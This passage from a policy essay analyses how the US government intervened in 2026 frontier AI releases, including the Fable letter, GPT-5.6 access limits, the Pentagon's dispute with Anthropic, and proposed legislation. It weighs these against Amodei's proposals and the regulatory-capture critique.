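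A supplier's promise of notice does not protect the firm from the government. In the earlier investment example, a believed notice rule made building at once (35) better than waiting (31.8). Now suppose that 10 points of the 30 per cent chance of withdrawal come from government action without notice, which leaves the product worth 40 instead of 100. Building at once yields:

0.7 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 − 100 = 29

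The firm now waits, although its supplier has kept every promise. In this example, the promise of notice no longer affects the firm's decision once the chance of a sudden government withdrawal exceeds about 5 per cent. A firm could reduce that chance by building on a less capable model, which is less likely to alarm officials, but its customers would get a worse product.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

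On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access to the company's next model, GPT-5.6, customer by customer. The next day Altman announced that OpenAI would offer the model first to selected partners approved by the administration and later to everyone else. According to Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, a source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

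Nobody defined the phrase. As Mowshowitz points out, it could mean that a model can do what only Mythos can do, or that it can reproduce any one of Mythos's findings. Many more models would meet the second definition.

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release but did not order it to, so there was no order to challenge in court. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Two weeks earlier, it had seen what happened to a competitor that refused a similar request.

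The request suggests that the government was not simply singling out Anthropic, as some critics had suspected. It also did less harm than the Fable order, because customers had not yet built anything on the model. But it was harder to plan around in one way, because a bank that wanted GPT-5.6 could not find out how to get onto the approved list or why a rival was already on it. Some observers warned that limits on release do not slow training, so companies' internal models will move further ahead of what the public can use.

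### A customer that rejected Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. After the contract talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products the government considers a danger to its systems. Anthropic sued.

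In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

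The August ruling protects a company from punishment for announcing limits, but the September ruling makes it riskier for the company to be able to enforce them. A promise that nobody will use a model for mass surveillance has little effect unless the company can detect and stop such use. A military customer can reasonably fear that a supplier with this ability could switch off or alter a tool during an operation. An agreed procedure, such as advance notice and a neutral arbitrator, might have addressed that fear without removing the limits.

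Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree to different terms with governments, so readers of the policy could not have known whether it would hold out in these talks. It did, with considerable losses, and this gave other customers better evidence that Anthropic means its limits than any published document could. But other AI companies learned that they can lose more than the contract if they refuse the government.

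The limits also applied only to Claude. By early May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, to deploy AI on classified work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Unless those agreements contain similar limits, Anthropic's refusal determined which company's AI the military would use, but not what the military would use AI for. Only a law could limit those uses for every supplier.

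The dispute made the Fable order harder to interpret. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. If the government had published a test in advance and applied it to every developer, outsiders could have checked whether officials were worried about hacking or were punishing a company they disliked.

### What the government has offered since

President Trump's executive order on AI, issued in June, tells federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing models before public release. A developer may give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. Kessler described this as the current framework for releases. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know about the "tools at our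 disposal" to limit models if they don't. A company that declines to take part risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

In September the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing for information about the framework the White House could use to review advanced models (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A developer invited to submit a model therefore could not read the rules officials might apply to it.

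The White House accord of 29 September covers AI companies' conduct and includes no promise about how the government will behave. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

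By 2 December, Congress had passed none of the several AI bills before it. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to amuseonx's opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill sorts developers by size, and large ones would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough. The commerce secretary could also suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

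### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asks for compulsory risk assessments, testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could block a release, or training inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary and secretive ones like those of June.

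Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project agrees that the government needs this power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is immature. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without settling arguments about what counts as an unacceptable risk.

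The waiting period comes closest to a fixed rule, but officials would still have to decide which models count as much more capable, and they could extend the period. Lifland's group estimates, with high uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that companies would satisfy the risk assessments only on paper, and takes Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 as a sign of this. Amodei wants to limit this danger by keeping companies that comply with the new law liable for harm caused by carelessness, and by letting states pass stricter laws in most areas.

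The table compares how the government has intervened so far with the alternatives.

| | Who decides | By what test | With what notice | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable letter, June | Commerce Department | None published | None | Licence application, talks or a lawsuit |
| GPT-5.6 request, June | White House | "Mythos-like" capability, undefined | Came before release | None, since there was no order |
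| Executive order, June | Agencies test, and companies choose whether to take part | Not public by September | Up to 30 days of testing before release | None needed unless a restriction follows |
| White House accord | Each company, its auditor and its board | Each company's own | None set | None |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency powers | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Provisional orders possible | Administrative review and limited court review |
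| Amodei's proposals | Government, using tests by licensed outsiders | "Unacceptable risk" | Not specified | A defined process, still to be written |

The two legislative proposals improve on the June letter most in the last column. They improve less on the test, because "imminent catastrophic risk" and "unacceptable risk" are standards, not rules. The Fable letter might even have met those standards, depending on whose account of the jailbreak was right. But under the proposals, Anthropic could have made the government defend its account before a third party.

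### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape regulation to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that big laboratories can absorb the cost of audits, while the many firms that make small custom models cannot. In September, he had also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they already set the pace of AI development and could slow down without anybody's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

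The fixed-cost argument is sound. If an audit costs $5 million (an invented figure), it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Whether the argument applies to a given bill depends on who has to pay. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessments would reach only the largest companies. Sacks has a stronger case against Anthropic's draft bill, described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. SB 53's threshold is ten times higher, and its main duties also depend on revenue. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller companies.

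A law aimed at the largest developers could protect them if assessors are scarce. The amuseonx newsletter describes a hypothetical case with three qualified assessors, a nine-month queue and a developer who fails without learning why. It suggests publishing waiting times, giving written reasons for every refusal and letting developers take their evidence to another assessor. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors study the market for assessors every year, but a queue may already have formed by the time they do.

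Gan's race model suggests that Sacks's advice to slow down without a law would not help much if rivals kept going. The advice also does not address the government's own conduct. Sacks defended the Fable letter, which in effect made a release depend on official approval, with no published conditions that a startup could have met.

The capture argument has little force against rules that restrict officials. Requiring officials to publish the test, give the company written reasons and let an emergency order lapse would cost a startup nothing. If the Commerce Department had been limited to a 14-day suspension of Fable unless it gave reasons for renewal, the order would have run out on 26 June, the day the department began to relax it. Officials could still have acted within hours on 12 June. The insurance firm would have known when to expect news and what the government had to show to keep the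 model switched off.
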